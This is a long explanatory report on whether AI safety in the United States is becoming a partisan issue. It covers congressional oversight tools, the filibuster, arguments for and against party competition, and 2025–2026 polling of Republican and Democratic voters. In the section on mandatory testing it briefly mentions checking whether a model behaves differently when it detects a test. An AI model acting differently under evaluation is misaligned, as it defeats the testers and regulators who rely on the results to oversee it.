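# AI safety and party politics in the United States: congressional oversight of AI compared with social media

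## What is being asked, and how Congress oversees technology

AI safety refers to the work and rules meant to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence. These harms include deliberate misuse, such as an attack on a computer network, and loss of human control over AI systems. In the United States, most of the debate about such rules concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A handful of companies build these models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Congress has passed no law on their safety, though members of both parties have written bills.

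An American's party is a fairly good guide to their opinion on guns or climate change. Some people who work on AI safety fear that the same will become true of AI, and want to keep it out of party politics. Others think a democracy ought to settle a question this large through party politics. Social media is the obvious comparison, because Congress has spent years questioning that industry too.

### What "partisan" can mean

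People who call AI a partisan issue may mean that Republicans and Democrats hold different positions on it, that the parties campaign on it, or that federal AI policy is tied to one president and will end when that president leaves office. These conditions often occur together, but each can occur alone.

*I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI*, a June 2026 NOTUS article by the journalist Anusha Mathur, used public statements and bills to sort 256 members of Congress by their general attitude to AI. Nearly 70 percent of the Republicans were positive and nearly 60 percent of the Democrats were critical. Fewer than 15 percent of the Republicans were critical, and fewer than 15 percent of the Democrats were positive. Mathur concedes that the sorting was subjective, and a general attitude to AI is not a view on frontier safety rules. Still, the gap is wide, and it seems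 to have developed before the parties began campaigning on it. When Mathur wrote to the members' offices to check the labels, anxious Democratic press staff called back to say that "critical" was too simple, and about a dozen Democrats left that category. Politicians who plan to campaign on a position do not usually ask a reporter to make it sound less definite. A disagreement over a law that has not been passed also does not depend on one president's term.

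Campaigning without disagreement is easier to find. Data centers are the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, and voters in many places dislike them. NPR's *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026) counted more than $45 million in spending since January on election ads that mentioned them. Through August, the ads supporting Republicans had cost just over $22 million and those supporting Democrats just over $21 million. Both sides made largely the same case, that data centers get too many tax breaks and push up electricity bills. No president owned the policy either, since Washington has little say in permits for new data centers. (Party competition over AI did take a sharper form in late October, when Curi (2026), in *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz*, reported a $4 million Democratic purchase of AI ads aimed at Republican incumbents in four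 swing House races.)

A policy can also depend on one president even when members of both parties agree on its substance. In September 2026 President Donald Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. His administration was already testing some advanced models. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, told Roll Call (*AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026) that it was doing so "informally" and that this was good. But he and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, had sponsored a bill to make such testing a standing program, "so we know that it's going to be done going forward." A new president can end an informal program by instructing the agency to stop, without having to campaign against it.

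Each condition calls for a different remedy. Lawmakers who disagree can bargain. A statute protects a policy from the next president, but it does not stop candidates from campaigning on it. Researchers distinguish polarization, a state in which the positions of the two parties or their voters lie far apart, from politicization, the process by which a question becomes a subject of party competition. A bipartisan measure has supporters in both parties. This is a weaker standard than nonpartisanship, which requires people to decide without regard to party.

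### The tools of oversight

Congressional oversight is Congress's monitoring of agencies and industries. The Constitution does not explicitly grant this power, but the Supreme Court has held that it follows from the power to make laws, because a legislature needs information to legislate well, as the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight and Investigations* (2024) explains. A committee must stay within its jurisdiction and have a valid legislative purpose. In *Watkins v. United States* (1957), the Court said that the power covers inquiries into "proposed or possibly needed statutes" as well as existing ones. This is important for AI because it lets Congress investigate with a possible frontier safety law in mind, even though no such law exists yet.

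In the textbook sense, Congress oversees the executive branch, the departments and agencies that carry out the laws under the president. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026), a handbook for members and their staff, mainly covers this kind of oversight but says its lessons generally apply to private firms too. In AI, the agencies include the Commerce Department and, within it, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, which was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. The firms are the model developers and their suppliers, such as the chip designer Nvidia. Agencies depend on Congress for their budgets, powers and existence, but companies don't, so until Congress passes a law, about the most it can do to a company is make it answer questions.

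| Tool | Who controls it | Effect on a company | Effect on an agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | Any member | The company may answer in part or not at all | Agencies have strong reasons to answer, but no member can force them alone |
| Hearing | Committee chairs, who come from the majority party | Executives face public questions, usually by invitation | Officials face the same, and explain their budgets every year |
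| Subpoena | In the House, nearly always the chair alone; in most Senate committees, the chair with the consent of the senior minority member | A legal order to produce documents or testify | The same, though the president may claim executive privilege, a qualified right to keep deliberations confidential |
| Commissioned report | Congress by law, or members by request to bodies such as the Government Accountability Office, its auditor | Indirect: the findings may prompt a hearing or a bill | Audits, and reports that the agency must write about itself |
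| Budget | Both chambers and the president | Little, except through federal contracts and grants | Congress can raise, cut or forbid spending for a stated purpose |
| Statute | Both chambers and the president | Binding duties and penalties | New duties, new powers, or abolition |

How much members of Congress can do with these tools depends on whether their party holds the majority. In the summer of 2026, a group of House Democrats sought answers from OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both just had major security incidents, including the hacking of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On August 10 Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, sent three letters. One asked the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, for public hearings with the chief executives of the largest AI companies under oath. The others went to the two companies. OpenAI's had 29 signatures, 23 questions and a deadline of August 24.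 As Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*, members of the minority party cannot convene a hearing, compel a witness or issue a subpoena, so the hearings were up to Johnson and the Republican committee chairs. The companies also faced no penalty for answering the letters incompletely. Both replied with some information, but on September 2 the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) called OpenAI's answer insufficient and complained that the company had not released the logs the letter asked for.

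A committee chair has more leverage. In November 2025 Andrew Garbarino, the New York Republican who chaired the House Homeland Security Committee, invited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify about Chinese state-sponsored hackers who had used the company's AI in an espionage campaign. The Washington Examiner's *House committee invites Anthropic CEO to testify on Chinese AI cyberattack* (2025) reported that Garbarino had also invited the head of Google Cloud. Accepting an invitation is voluntary, as is answering a letter, but the recipients know that a committee can follow an invitation with a subpoena.

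A witness who defies a subpoena risks a criminal prosecution for contempt of Congress or a civil suit in federal court. Prosecution is a weaker threat against an official of the current administration, because the Justice Department, which answers to the same president, decides whether to prosecute. Companies do not automatically have this protection and cannot claim executive privilege, but they keep their constitutional rights, including those under the First, Fourth and Fifth Amendments.

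Political scientists describe two styles of oversight, and the manual uses their terms. In "police patrols," Congress inspects a sample of what agencies do, on its own initiative and on a regular schedule, as in the yearly budget hearings. In "fire alarm" oversight, it waits for citizens, interest groups or the press to report a problem and then responds. The manual's example of an alarm is the discovery in 2014 that veterans had died while waiting for care at government hospitals, after which members of both parties investigated and Congress passed a law. Casar's letters were also a response to an alarm. A patrol of frontier AI would need something to inspect regularly, and there is little to inspect without a statute that requires companies to report.

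Party interest plays a part in all of this. The Congressional Research Service lists favorable publicity and "winning electoral support from constituents and outside groups" among the ordinary purposes of oversight. It also says that bipartisanship helps make oversight effective, because members get more done when the parties work together. An investigation can therefore be both partisan and useful, and the fact that one party began it is weak evidence that it will find nothing.

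### Why the Senate usually needs both parties

A majority can investigate by itself, at least in the House, but it can seldom legislate by itself because of the filibuster, in which a minority of senators blocks a bill by refusing to let debate end. A bill needs only a simple majority to pass the Senate, but the chamber must first agree to hold the final vote. According to Brookings' *What is the Senate filibuster*, the majority leader first asks all 100 senators to consent. If anyone objects, the leader typically files a motion to close debate, known as cloture. Cloture takes three-fifths of all senators, normally 60. The Congressional Research Service's *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate* notes that most bills are open to at least two filibusters, one on the motion to take up the bill and another on the bill itself.

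In practice, 41 senators can block a bill that 59 support, without having to stand and talk. Most nominations, however, need only a simple majority. So do reconciliation bills, a special class of budget measure on spending and taxes, but strict rules limit what they may contain, and safety duties for AI developers would be hard to include. Ordinary annual spending bills can be filibustered like any other bill.

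The 60-vote requirement is a Senate rule, not part of the Constitution, and a majority could override it with 51 votes. Democrats are divided about whether to try. Chuck Schumer, who kept his post as Senate Democratic leader on December 1, has not committed either way. Trump spent much of 2026 urging Senate Republicans to abolish the rule, and their leader replied that there were not enough votes. Mesa's *Chuck Schumer’s Victory Preserves Democrats’ Biggest Obstacle* describes a smaller proposal from Jeff Merkley, an Oregon Democrat, and Steve Daines, a Montana Republican, which would keep the threshold but let bipartisan bills pass with a simple majority. Its sponsors need 67 votes to adopt it.

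### Preemption and Section 230

Preemption is the power of a federal law to displace state laws on the same matter. It matters for AI because states can pass their own AI laws while Congress does nothing. A federal bill may therefore replace strong state rules with weaker national ones, or fifty sets of rules with one. A bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would preempt state laws on AI development for three years. In this debate, a "moratorium" is a proposed temporary ban on state laws regulating AI.

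Section 230, a provision enacted in 1996, shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post. It also protects them when they remove posts. Removal is one form of content moderation, which also includes labeling and demoting posts. Much of the debate in Congress over social media has been about whether to narrow these protections.

### The position in December 2026

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the elections of November 3, 2026, and will control them from January 3, 2027. They will hold 56 Senate seats, their largest majority there since 2009 (Greene, 2026, *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?*), and at least 258 of the 435 House seats (PBS News, 2026, *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats*). Trump, a Republican, stays in office until January 2029 and can veto any bill. Overriding a veto takes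 a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Even if every Democrat voted the same way, the party would need four Republican senators to end a filibuster, and 11 Republican senators and up to 32 House Republicans to override a veto. Abolishing the filibuster would remove the need for the four senators but would not change the number of votes needed to override a veto.

Investigations don't depend on the same vote counts. NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) predicted that inquiries in both chambers would hamper Trump's last two years, and *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) is a running list of the technology investigations that lawmakers have promised. On November 23 Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming Democratic Speaker, announced a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of alleged malfeasance at Nvidia and alleged corruption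 at the Commerce Department. A Democratic House would therefore be examining a Republican cabinet secretary as well as a company.

Democrats also say they want laws. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026) summarizes the party's argument that AI's rapid growth demands action. Some members are trying to create bodies that both parties would use. Two House Democrats and a Republican are starting a caucus on AI safety, and Elissa Slotkin, a Democratic senator from Michigan, wants a joint committee of both chambers, modeled on the one Congress set up for atomic energy in 1946. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* describes both plans and many bills still waiting in committee.

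Whether any of those bills can win the votes of four Republican senators and a president's signature depends partly on questions that evidence can settle. Do Republican and Democratic voters want different rules for AI, or do they want the same rules but disagree about who should be in charge of them? Does their trust in a regulator change with the party in the White House? If a party leader takes a side, do voters follow? Which AI bills split lawmakers? Did Congress pass little on social media because the parties fought, or for reasons that would have stopped it anyway? Surveys and roll calls can inform, but not settle, the question of whether the parties *should* fight over AI safety.

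## Arguments for and against party competition over AI safety

People who want to keep AI safety out of party competition still make political demands. They want the government to test models, control chip exports and sign treaties. They fear that one party will adopt these demands as its own and the other will reject them for that reason.

### The case for keeping AI safety out

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

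1. Rules that only one party supports fall when that party loses power.
2. Once the parties take sides, voters copy their own party's position and stop weighing the evidence.
3. A federal law needs votes from both parties.
4. An AI catastrophe would hurt Republicans and Democrats alike, so neither party gains by opposing protection against it.
5. Therefore, politicians and advocates should keep AI safety out of party competition.

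Of the rules that one party makes alone, executive policy is the easiest to reverse, and the Trump administration has already reversed some of it on AI. In 2025, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI, told partner scientists to remove "AI safety" from the skills it expected of them. In June of that year, the Commerce Department gave CAISI its present name and changed its mission from advancing the science of AI safety to evaluating and enhancing American innovation, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*

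Statutes last much longer. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, cites research by the political scientists Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, who found that about 1 percent of young federal programs ended in any given year and about 15 percent within 20 years. Programs that survived their first decade or so were much less likely to end. LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* (2015), which covers major repeals from 1877 to 2012, found that repeal is most likely when a unified majority returns to power after a long time in the minority. But the political scientist Jordan Ragusa, who co-wrote a history of repeals, argued in Econlib's *Undoing Past Policies* that the Republicans who took over Congress in 2025 would find it surprisingly difficult to undo Democratic laws.

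A law can also survive in a weaker form. Democrats passed the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, without Republican votes. Republicans failed to repeal it, but according to *After Defeat* they removed the penalty for going without insurance, narrowed the law's reach and made it harder to carry out. A one-party AI safety law would probably be weakened in a similar way. That is a smaller loss than the premise suggests, but it could still be serious. A rule that companies must test their models does little without a penalty for ignoring it. Some of the people most worried about frontier AI expect the greatest danger in the next ten years, when a new program would be most vulnerable to such changes.

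The premise about voters concerns party cues, which are signals of where a party or its leader stands. Voters may adopt these positions as their own, and experiments can measure how strongly they do so on AI. Following a cue can be reasonable, since few voters have time to study how AI models are tested. Protect Democracy (2023) explains that a party's "brand" simplifies the decision for them. This shortcut works only if someone in the party weighed the evidence before its leader took a position.

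Leicht, in *Seductive Salience*, doubts that this happens once an AI question becomes prominent. Politicians attach a big new issue to the case they were already making. Bernie Sanders, the Vermont senator, uses AI to argue against corporations, and Hawley uses it to argue against the large technology companies. Support for AI rules then rises and falls with unemployment and prices, regardless of what AI models are doing. Leicht accepts this on questions such as redistribution after job losses, where nothing would pass without public pressure. But Leicht thinks frontier safety needs more precise rules, and that a blunt rule could backfire by leading companies to keep their best models for internal use. Leicht therefore wants experts, companies and lawmakers to compromise before the public pays much attention, and suggests that political donors on both sides should spend money to keep the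 subject quiet.

Leicht admits to losing sleep over the obvious democratic objection, but answers that elected representatives are entitled to attempt a solution during their term and that voters can judge the result afterwards. This is reasonable but incomplete, because voters have to know that there was a deal and who made it. If both parties made it quietly, voters have nobody to vote against.

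In the next Congress, a federal AI law will need support from both parties because of the filibuster and Trump's veto. In September, Basu (2026) wrote in *Washington's AI paralysis* that consensus on federal AI rules was unlikely before early 2029, whoever won Congress. Candidates can still campaign on the subject, since parties can fight over an issue during an election and bargain over it afterward, and the fight may be what makes them bargain. Leicht similarly warns the AI industry that companies that refuse moderate rules now will get harsher ones from populists later. In many states, a law doesn't need bipartisan support, because one party holds the governorship and both chambers.

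Two parties can share an interest in avoiding a catastrophe and still disagree about how likely it is. Trump dismissed the warnings of September 2026 as talk of "things that won't happen" and added, "Whoever wins AI wins." People who believe this also want to prevent a disaster, but the one they fear is a Chinese lead in AI. Climate change also threatens the voters of both parties, and it did not bring the parties together.

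*The Current AI Strategic Landscape*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people who work on AI safety discuss strategy, warns that a left-right split would mean "a lot of trouble" and that one is almost inevitably coming. Others in that community have proposed ways to prevent it:

- Advocates would describe AI safety as a technical problem and appeal to values that both parties hold, such as concern for future generations.
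- They would stay on neutral terms with AI ethics, a field that studies harms such as biased models and that many conservatives associate with the left.
- They would insist on sponsors from both parties for any bill they endorse, and keep their opinions on housing or the Middle East to themselves.
- Experts would brief members of both parties every year and give journalists of different leanings early access to the same findings.
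- Companies would report incidents to a confidential database, as pilots do in aviation.
- Forums of experts and ordinary citizens would discuss the rules before party leaders had taken positions.

The model for much of this is the protection of the ozone layer, where the evidence was clear and industry helped design the remedy.

The proposals for collecting evidence are worth having whatever the parties do. The proposals about presentation are weaker because advocates don't control what party leaders say, and a president can tie AI safety to one party in a single post. Saunders, in *AIPolitics 19*, expects AI to "sort into partisan politics the same way trade and immigration did," through existing coalitions. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, list the choice of policy tools as one of four possible triggers for a party split. A lawmaker may accept that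 a danger is real but object to the remedy, and careful wording won't remove that objection.

### The case for party competition

The opposing argument also has four premises:

1. Voters can hold a party to account only if the parties offer different policies.
2. A question that few voters think about gets attention when politicians fight over it.
3. Agreement between the parties may be weak, or may suit the industry better than the public.
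4. The parties disagree in good faith about how much the government should do and who should bear the costs.
5. Therefore, the parties should take distinct positions on AI safety and let voters choose.

The claim about accountability comes from the theory of responsible party government. Its best-known statement is a 1950 report by a committee of the American Political Science Association, led by E. E. Schattschneider, written when the two parties were hard to tell apart on many questions. In the report's opening part, *The Need for Greater Party Responsibility*, the committee reasoned that most Americans influence public affairs mainly by choosing between parties at elections, and that this choice means something only if each party commits itself to a program and is united enough to carry it out. Voters can then reward or punish the party in power, while the opposition criticizes it and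 offers an alternative. "The public can hold a party responsible only if it has a choice," the committee wrote, and it complained that regular coalitions across party lines take that choice away. On this view, if a bipartisan group of senators wrote a weak AI law and a disaster followed, voters would have no clear way to punish anyone.

The committee said that parties need not take a position on every controversy, and that voters should judge an opposition party partly on the bipartisan policies it supports. It also expected clearer party programs to make debate more reasonable, because it saw "no real ideological division in the American electorate." That claim is much harder to believe now. 3:16 AM's review, *APSA Presidential Task Force on Political Parties, More Than Red and Blue*, points out that the association's later report, *More Than Red and Blue*, is much more cautious. The report's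 foreword explicitly declines to recommend responsible parties as a solution.

*Party Responsibility*, an early critique of the 1950 report, objected that the committee had confused majority rule with rule by the majority party, since a majority can include members of both parties. The American system also poses a problem for the theory, because a party can be held responsible for its program only if it has the power to carry it out. If a Democratic Congress and a Republican president fail to agree on an AI safety law, each side will blame the other, and voters will have trouble telling who is right.

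Schattschneider's later *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope* (1957) makes a different argument, about who takes part in a conflict. In his example, Tom and Dick are in a dispute, and if Harry joins in, the balance changes, whatever Harry does. People who expect to win a private dispute therefore try to keep it private, and people who are losing try to bring in the public. On this view, much of politics is a struggle, before anyone votes, over what the question is and who gets to take part. This is a strong reply to those who would leave frontier safety to experts and a few senators, since keeping the group small favors whoever is already in it.

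In the same address, however, Schattschneider warned that conflicts are unequal and that larger ones swallow smaller ones. A party fight over frontier safety would be part of a much larger one about Trump, prices and immigration, and might be lost in it. Leicht reaches the same conclusion nearly 70 years later.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that when the public ranks an issue low, elites and institutions decide it, and that on AI this favors faster development. They want campaigns that make AI matter more to voters. But when they tested messages on 1,063 people, those about risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize. Existential risk, meaning human extinction or something close to it, came last in every demographic group. Public pressure might therefore produce laws about layoffs and children's chatbots without addressing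 frontier models.

In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. They showed respondents competing political narratives about the economic effects of AI and automation, then measured their policy preferences and whether they signed online petitions. The narratives moved preferences in the expected directions but made people less likely to take part, and they reduced support for the more extreme petitions. These results give only modest reason to doubt that party competition over AI safety would mobilize the public or polarize it, because a survey about jobs differs greatly from years of campaigning about safety.

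Real campaigns give some evidence the other way. When a super PAC funded by the AI industry attacked Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who had written an AI safety bill, the attention boosted his congressional campaign, according to Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*. After the 2026 midterms, Bernie Sanders told CNN that AI had become a major campaign issue and that senators were "beginning to wake up," as Newsweek reported. However, Bores was running in a Democratic primary, and his fight with the industry drew attention without Republican involvement.

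In *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026), Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier also want a public fight over AI more than a fight between parties. Writing in March, they complained that few leaders were taking a strong stand on AI and invited candidates "of either political party" to campaign against its harms. Their main evidence is that an organized industry prevailed over a broad consensus that nobody campaigned on. Most voters wanted regulators involved in AI, and Congress had rejected a moratorium on state AI laws almost unanimously, but in December 2025 Trump signed an executive order telling the administration to sue states that regulate AI and to withhold money from them. They conclude that AI is now "a political issue that voters must decide on."

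Industry may also shape the consensus. Gold and Wu (2026) reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that OpenAI was the most supportive of the bipartisan AI talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how Google and Anthropic present AI as a contest with hostile countries, and argues that this encourages acceleration over regulation. Similar agreement exists abroad. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of debates about AI and work in 33 parliaments, found that the mainstream right, the radical right and, on balance, the social democrats all favored helping AI spread. Only the radical left mainly wanted to restrict it, so voters who want restrictions but dislike the radical left have no party that represents them.

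Leicht observes in *The Devil You Know* that technology donors on the right mostly win on issues that few people follow, because they face stronger groups on more prominent ones. If so, keeping public attention away from frontier safety would leave it among the issues where those donors are strongest.

A company's support for a bill is weak evidence that the bill is bad. Companies know their own models, and by September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI were all calling for a slower race. Some of Trump's allies saw that as a trick to get rules that favor the biggest firms, so people who want more regulation and people who want less both suspect the industry of writing the rules. A more useful test is whether a bill would make a company do anything it would not otherwise do.

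The remaining premise, about good faith, is the hardest for the other camp to answer. Tom McClintock, a California Republican, told NOTUS that the less the government is involved in AI, "the better." David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, argued that companies worried about the pace can slow down without forcing their competitors to do the same. Johnson agreed, and warned Congress against rushing into rules it doesn't yet understand. The usual reply to Sacks is that a company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals, so only a rule for everyone will work. By contrast, Bernie Sanders and Casar want to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and to imprison violators for up to 20 years. More testing would inform this dispute, but people would still disagree about how far to trust the government with power over an industry.

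Party is an imperfect guide to these views. Basu reported that the Republican Senate leader, John Thune, was working with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, on a plan to make companies test for catastrophic risks and report them, and that Hawley was investigating AI's "existential risk." Some of the difference between parties may also depend on which party is in office. In the 33 parliaments, governing parties were more likely than opposition parties to describe AI as an opportunity, even after the researchers accounted for party family, country and year.

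### Shared measurements, contested rules

A third position, between the two camps, is that experts whom both parties trust should measure the risks, while politicians argue about how much risk to accept and what to do about it. Congress already handles spending this way. The Congressional Budget Office estimates a bill's cost, and members decide whether it is worth the money. In December 2026 John Curtis, a Utah Republican, and Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Delaware Democrat, previewed a Senate bill to strengthen independent oversight of AI safety research. According to Utah Policy's *Curtis, Blunt Rochester Discuss Bipartisan Approach to AI Safety with POLITICO* (2026), they want policymakers to have objective information and not to rely only on what the companies tell them.

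A new president can redirect a measuring body that lacks protection in law, as CAISI's change of name and mission shows. Deciding what to measure is also partly political. *Sociopolitical Risks of AI* argues that evaluators should look beyond individual models to how they could affect institutions, for example by flooding government agencies with more submissions than their staff can read. If an agency tests only for cyberattacks and biological weapons, lawmakers will get good data on those risks but none on others.

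Mandatory testing before release is a useful case for trying out the division. Suppose a law required every frontier developer to find out whether a new model could break into the computers that run a power grid, and let an agency delay the release. Testers can measure how often the model succeeds on a simulated network, how much the results vary, and whether the model behaves differently when it detects a test. To turn a success rate into a probability of real harm, they also need to estimate how many attackers there are and how good real defenses are. Those estimates will be rough, but they concern facts, and Republicans and Democrats have no reason to want different methods for making them.

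Officials who agree about a model's test results can still disagree about whether to delay its release. Let *p* be the probability that releasing the model leads to a major attack, *H* the harm such an attack would do, and *B* the benefit of releasing it now rather than later. One simple rule is to delay if *p* × *H* is greater than *B*, which means *p* is greater than *B*/*H*. Suppose, for illustration, that *H* is $100 billion. An official who puts *B* at $1 billion will delay if *p* is above 1 percent. Another, who thinks staying ahead of China is worth an additional $4 billion, will delay only if *p* is above 5 percent. If both officials estimate from the tests that *p* is 3 percent, the first will delay the model and the second will release it.

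Honest testers would probably report a range. If they could say only that *p* was between 0.5 and 8 percent, both thresholds would fall inside it, and the outcome would depend on whether the company had to prove the model safe or the agency had to prove it dangerous. That is a choice about values, and the parties have long differed on it. Which harms to test for, which developers to cover, who pays and whether the public sees the results are also choices about values. How hard to test is a question of both fact and values, because researchers can estimate what another month of testing would probably reveal, but somebody has to decide whether that is worth the delay.

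The division therefore works for much of the testing but little of the related law. With a bipartisan testing body, the parties would still disagree about a lot, but they would at least be using the same data.

### The facts behind each argument

Each argument depends on a factual claim that evidence could support or undermine.

| Argument | Factual claim on which it depends |
|---|---|
| One-party rules fall | A safety law that one party passed would lose most of its effect after that party lost power |
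| Voters stop weighing evidence | People change their views on AI safety rules to match their party's leaders, even when the evidence points the other way |
| Laws need both parties | Campaigning on AI makes members of the other party less willing to vote for AI bills |
| A catastrophe would spare neither party | Leaders of both parties would judge the risk similarly if they saw the same evidence |
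| Accountability needs a choice | Voters can tell which party is responsible for AI policy, and some of them vote on it |
| Conflict brings attention | Party conflict raises interest in frontier safety as well as in jobs, children and electricity bills |
| Consensus may be weak | Quiet bipartisan talks produce bills that ask less of companies than public pressure does |
| The parties differ in good faith | Party differences on AI come from lasting views about government and would survive a change of president |
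| Measurement can be nonpartisan | A testing body can keep the trust of both parties when the White House changes hands |

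## Surveys of what Republican and Democratic voters want

Republicans and Democrats were about equally worried about AI in June 2025, after concern had risen among Democrats and fallen among Republicans. Since 2021 the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization, has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reported that the share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited rose from 31 percent in 2021 to 46 percent in 2023 and 51 percent in June 2025. Republicans were more worried than Democrats at first, but their share fell from 59 percent in 2023 to 50 percent in June 2025.

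In polls from 2026, Democrats are more worried than Republicans. This suggests that the parties had similar levels of concern only while Democrats were overtaking Republicans, though a lasting agreement is still possible. The size of the gap depends heavily on the question.

### Worry

In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute, which polls on AI and favors regulating it, asked 1,007 likely voters a question much like Pew's. The institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 61 percent of Democrats and 52 percent of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI. Pew and the institute recruit respondents differently, which may account for some of this 9-point gap.

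The gap is wider on jobs. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) covers 1,330 adult citizens interviewed in February and March. Among those with jobs, 50 percent of Democrats and 32 percent of Republicans were somewhat or very worried that they would lose their job or some of their hours because of AI.

Few people in either party are enthusiastic about AI. In Annenberg's survey, 17 percent of respondents expected AI to be good for the country over the next ten years, and 42 percent expected it to be bad. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026), a survey of almost 6,200 Americans for the conservative Institute for Family Studies, 36 percent called AI "a big threat" and another 35 percent called it "concerning."

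Some of this worry is about the dangers that AI safety rules are meant to prevent. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, 73 percent of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Asked which worried them more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to do harm and 33 percent chose AI agents doing harm on their own.

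### Support for rules in general

Annenberg found that 77 percent of Democrats, 72 percent of independents and 53 percent of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. That is a majority of each group, but the parties differ by 24 points. Respondents were comparing the rules they wanted with what the government had done, which in early 2026 meant Trump's government. A Republican and a Democrat who wanted identical rules could therefore have answered differently because only the Republican trusted the president to deal with AI.

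The gap between the parties is smaller when the question doesn't mention the government's record. Gallup asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, and 88 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of Republicans said yes. Quinnipiac asked about making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development." Eighty-six percent of adults were in favor and 9 percent were opposed, so the parties can't be very far apart. If Republicans are three in ten adults, at most 30 percent of them were opposed, and that would require every opponent to be a Republican.

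Many Republican voters don't yet apply their usual skepticism of regulation to AI. In a November 2025 poll of 2,257 likely voters, the progressive advocacy group Demand Progress asked what worried them more about regulating AI, and then what worried them more about regulating business in general (*National AI Toplines*, 2025). On AI, 71 percent of Democrats and 62 percent of Republicans chose the same answer, a gap of 9 points. On business in general, the gap was at least 34 points.

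Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* describes a poll in which 66 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans supported strict AI regulation. The pollsters found that party had no significant effect once they accounted for race, education, gender, income, age and ideology. But ideology is a large part of what separates Republicans from Democrats. Controlling for it means comparing conservative Republicans with the few conservative Democrats, which is a poor measure of how the two parties' voters differ overall. The 12-point gap is more useful to a senator trying to gauge support among those voters.

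### Support for particular rules

Republicans and Democrats are often closer on the details of AI policy than on its general aims, whereas in most policy areas people agree on a general aim but disagree about the details.

The most careful evidence comes from the University of Maryland. Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports on 1,202 adults surveyed in July and August 2025. The researchers first gave respondents a briefing on each proposal, then the strongest arguments on both sides, and only then asked for a decision. Experts from each side of the debate had reviewed the text. Between 59 and 69 percent found the arguments against regulating decision-making AI convincing, including the one that caution would hurt innovation. Most of them supported the rules anyway:

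- Making AI programs that take important decisions, such as those in hiring or health care, pass a government test before use had the support of 84 percent of Republicans and 81 percent of Democrats.
- For government audits of programs already in use, the figures were 82 and 78 percent.
- For a duty to tell the government on request how a company had trained such a program, they were 77 and 76 percent.
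- For a treaty banning weapons that choose and fire on targets without human control, they were 75 and 77 percent.

Overall support for the first two rules had changed by no more than two points since the program's March 2024 survey, under a Democratic president. Support for the treaty had fallen from 81 to 74 percent. However, these rules cover AI in hiring, banking or war, and testing a hiring program for bias differs from testing whether a frontier model can build a weapon.

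The AI Policy Institute asked about frontier models and found that 72 percent of each party supported mandatory safety testing before release. A guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems was supported by 88 percent of Democrats and 83 percent of Republicans. Republicans were often more supportive than Democrats of rules concerning national security. Controls on exporting AI to adversaries had the support of 72 percent of Republicans and 61 percent of Democrats, and national-security testing of the most capable models had the support of 65 percent of Republicans and 56 percent of Democrats.

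The institute heads this part of its findings "Partisan differences are negligible," but its sample is too small to show that. The margin of error was 4.2 points for all 1,007 voters. Only about 339 were Republicans, so the margin for Republicans alone was roughly 7 points (4.2 × √(1,007/339)). If there were about as many Democrats, the margin on the difference between the parties was about 10 points, or somewhat less on questions where nearly everyone agreed. The parties could therefore differ by several points on testing without it showing in the poll, though a gap of 30 points, which is common on other issues, would have been obvious.

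### The pace of development

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 63 percent held this view in a February Pew survey of 5,119 adults. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports 64 percent in a late September poll by AP-NORC, a joint polling center of the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organization NORC.

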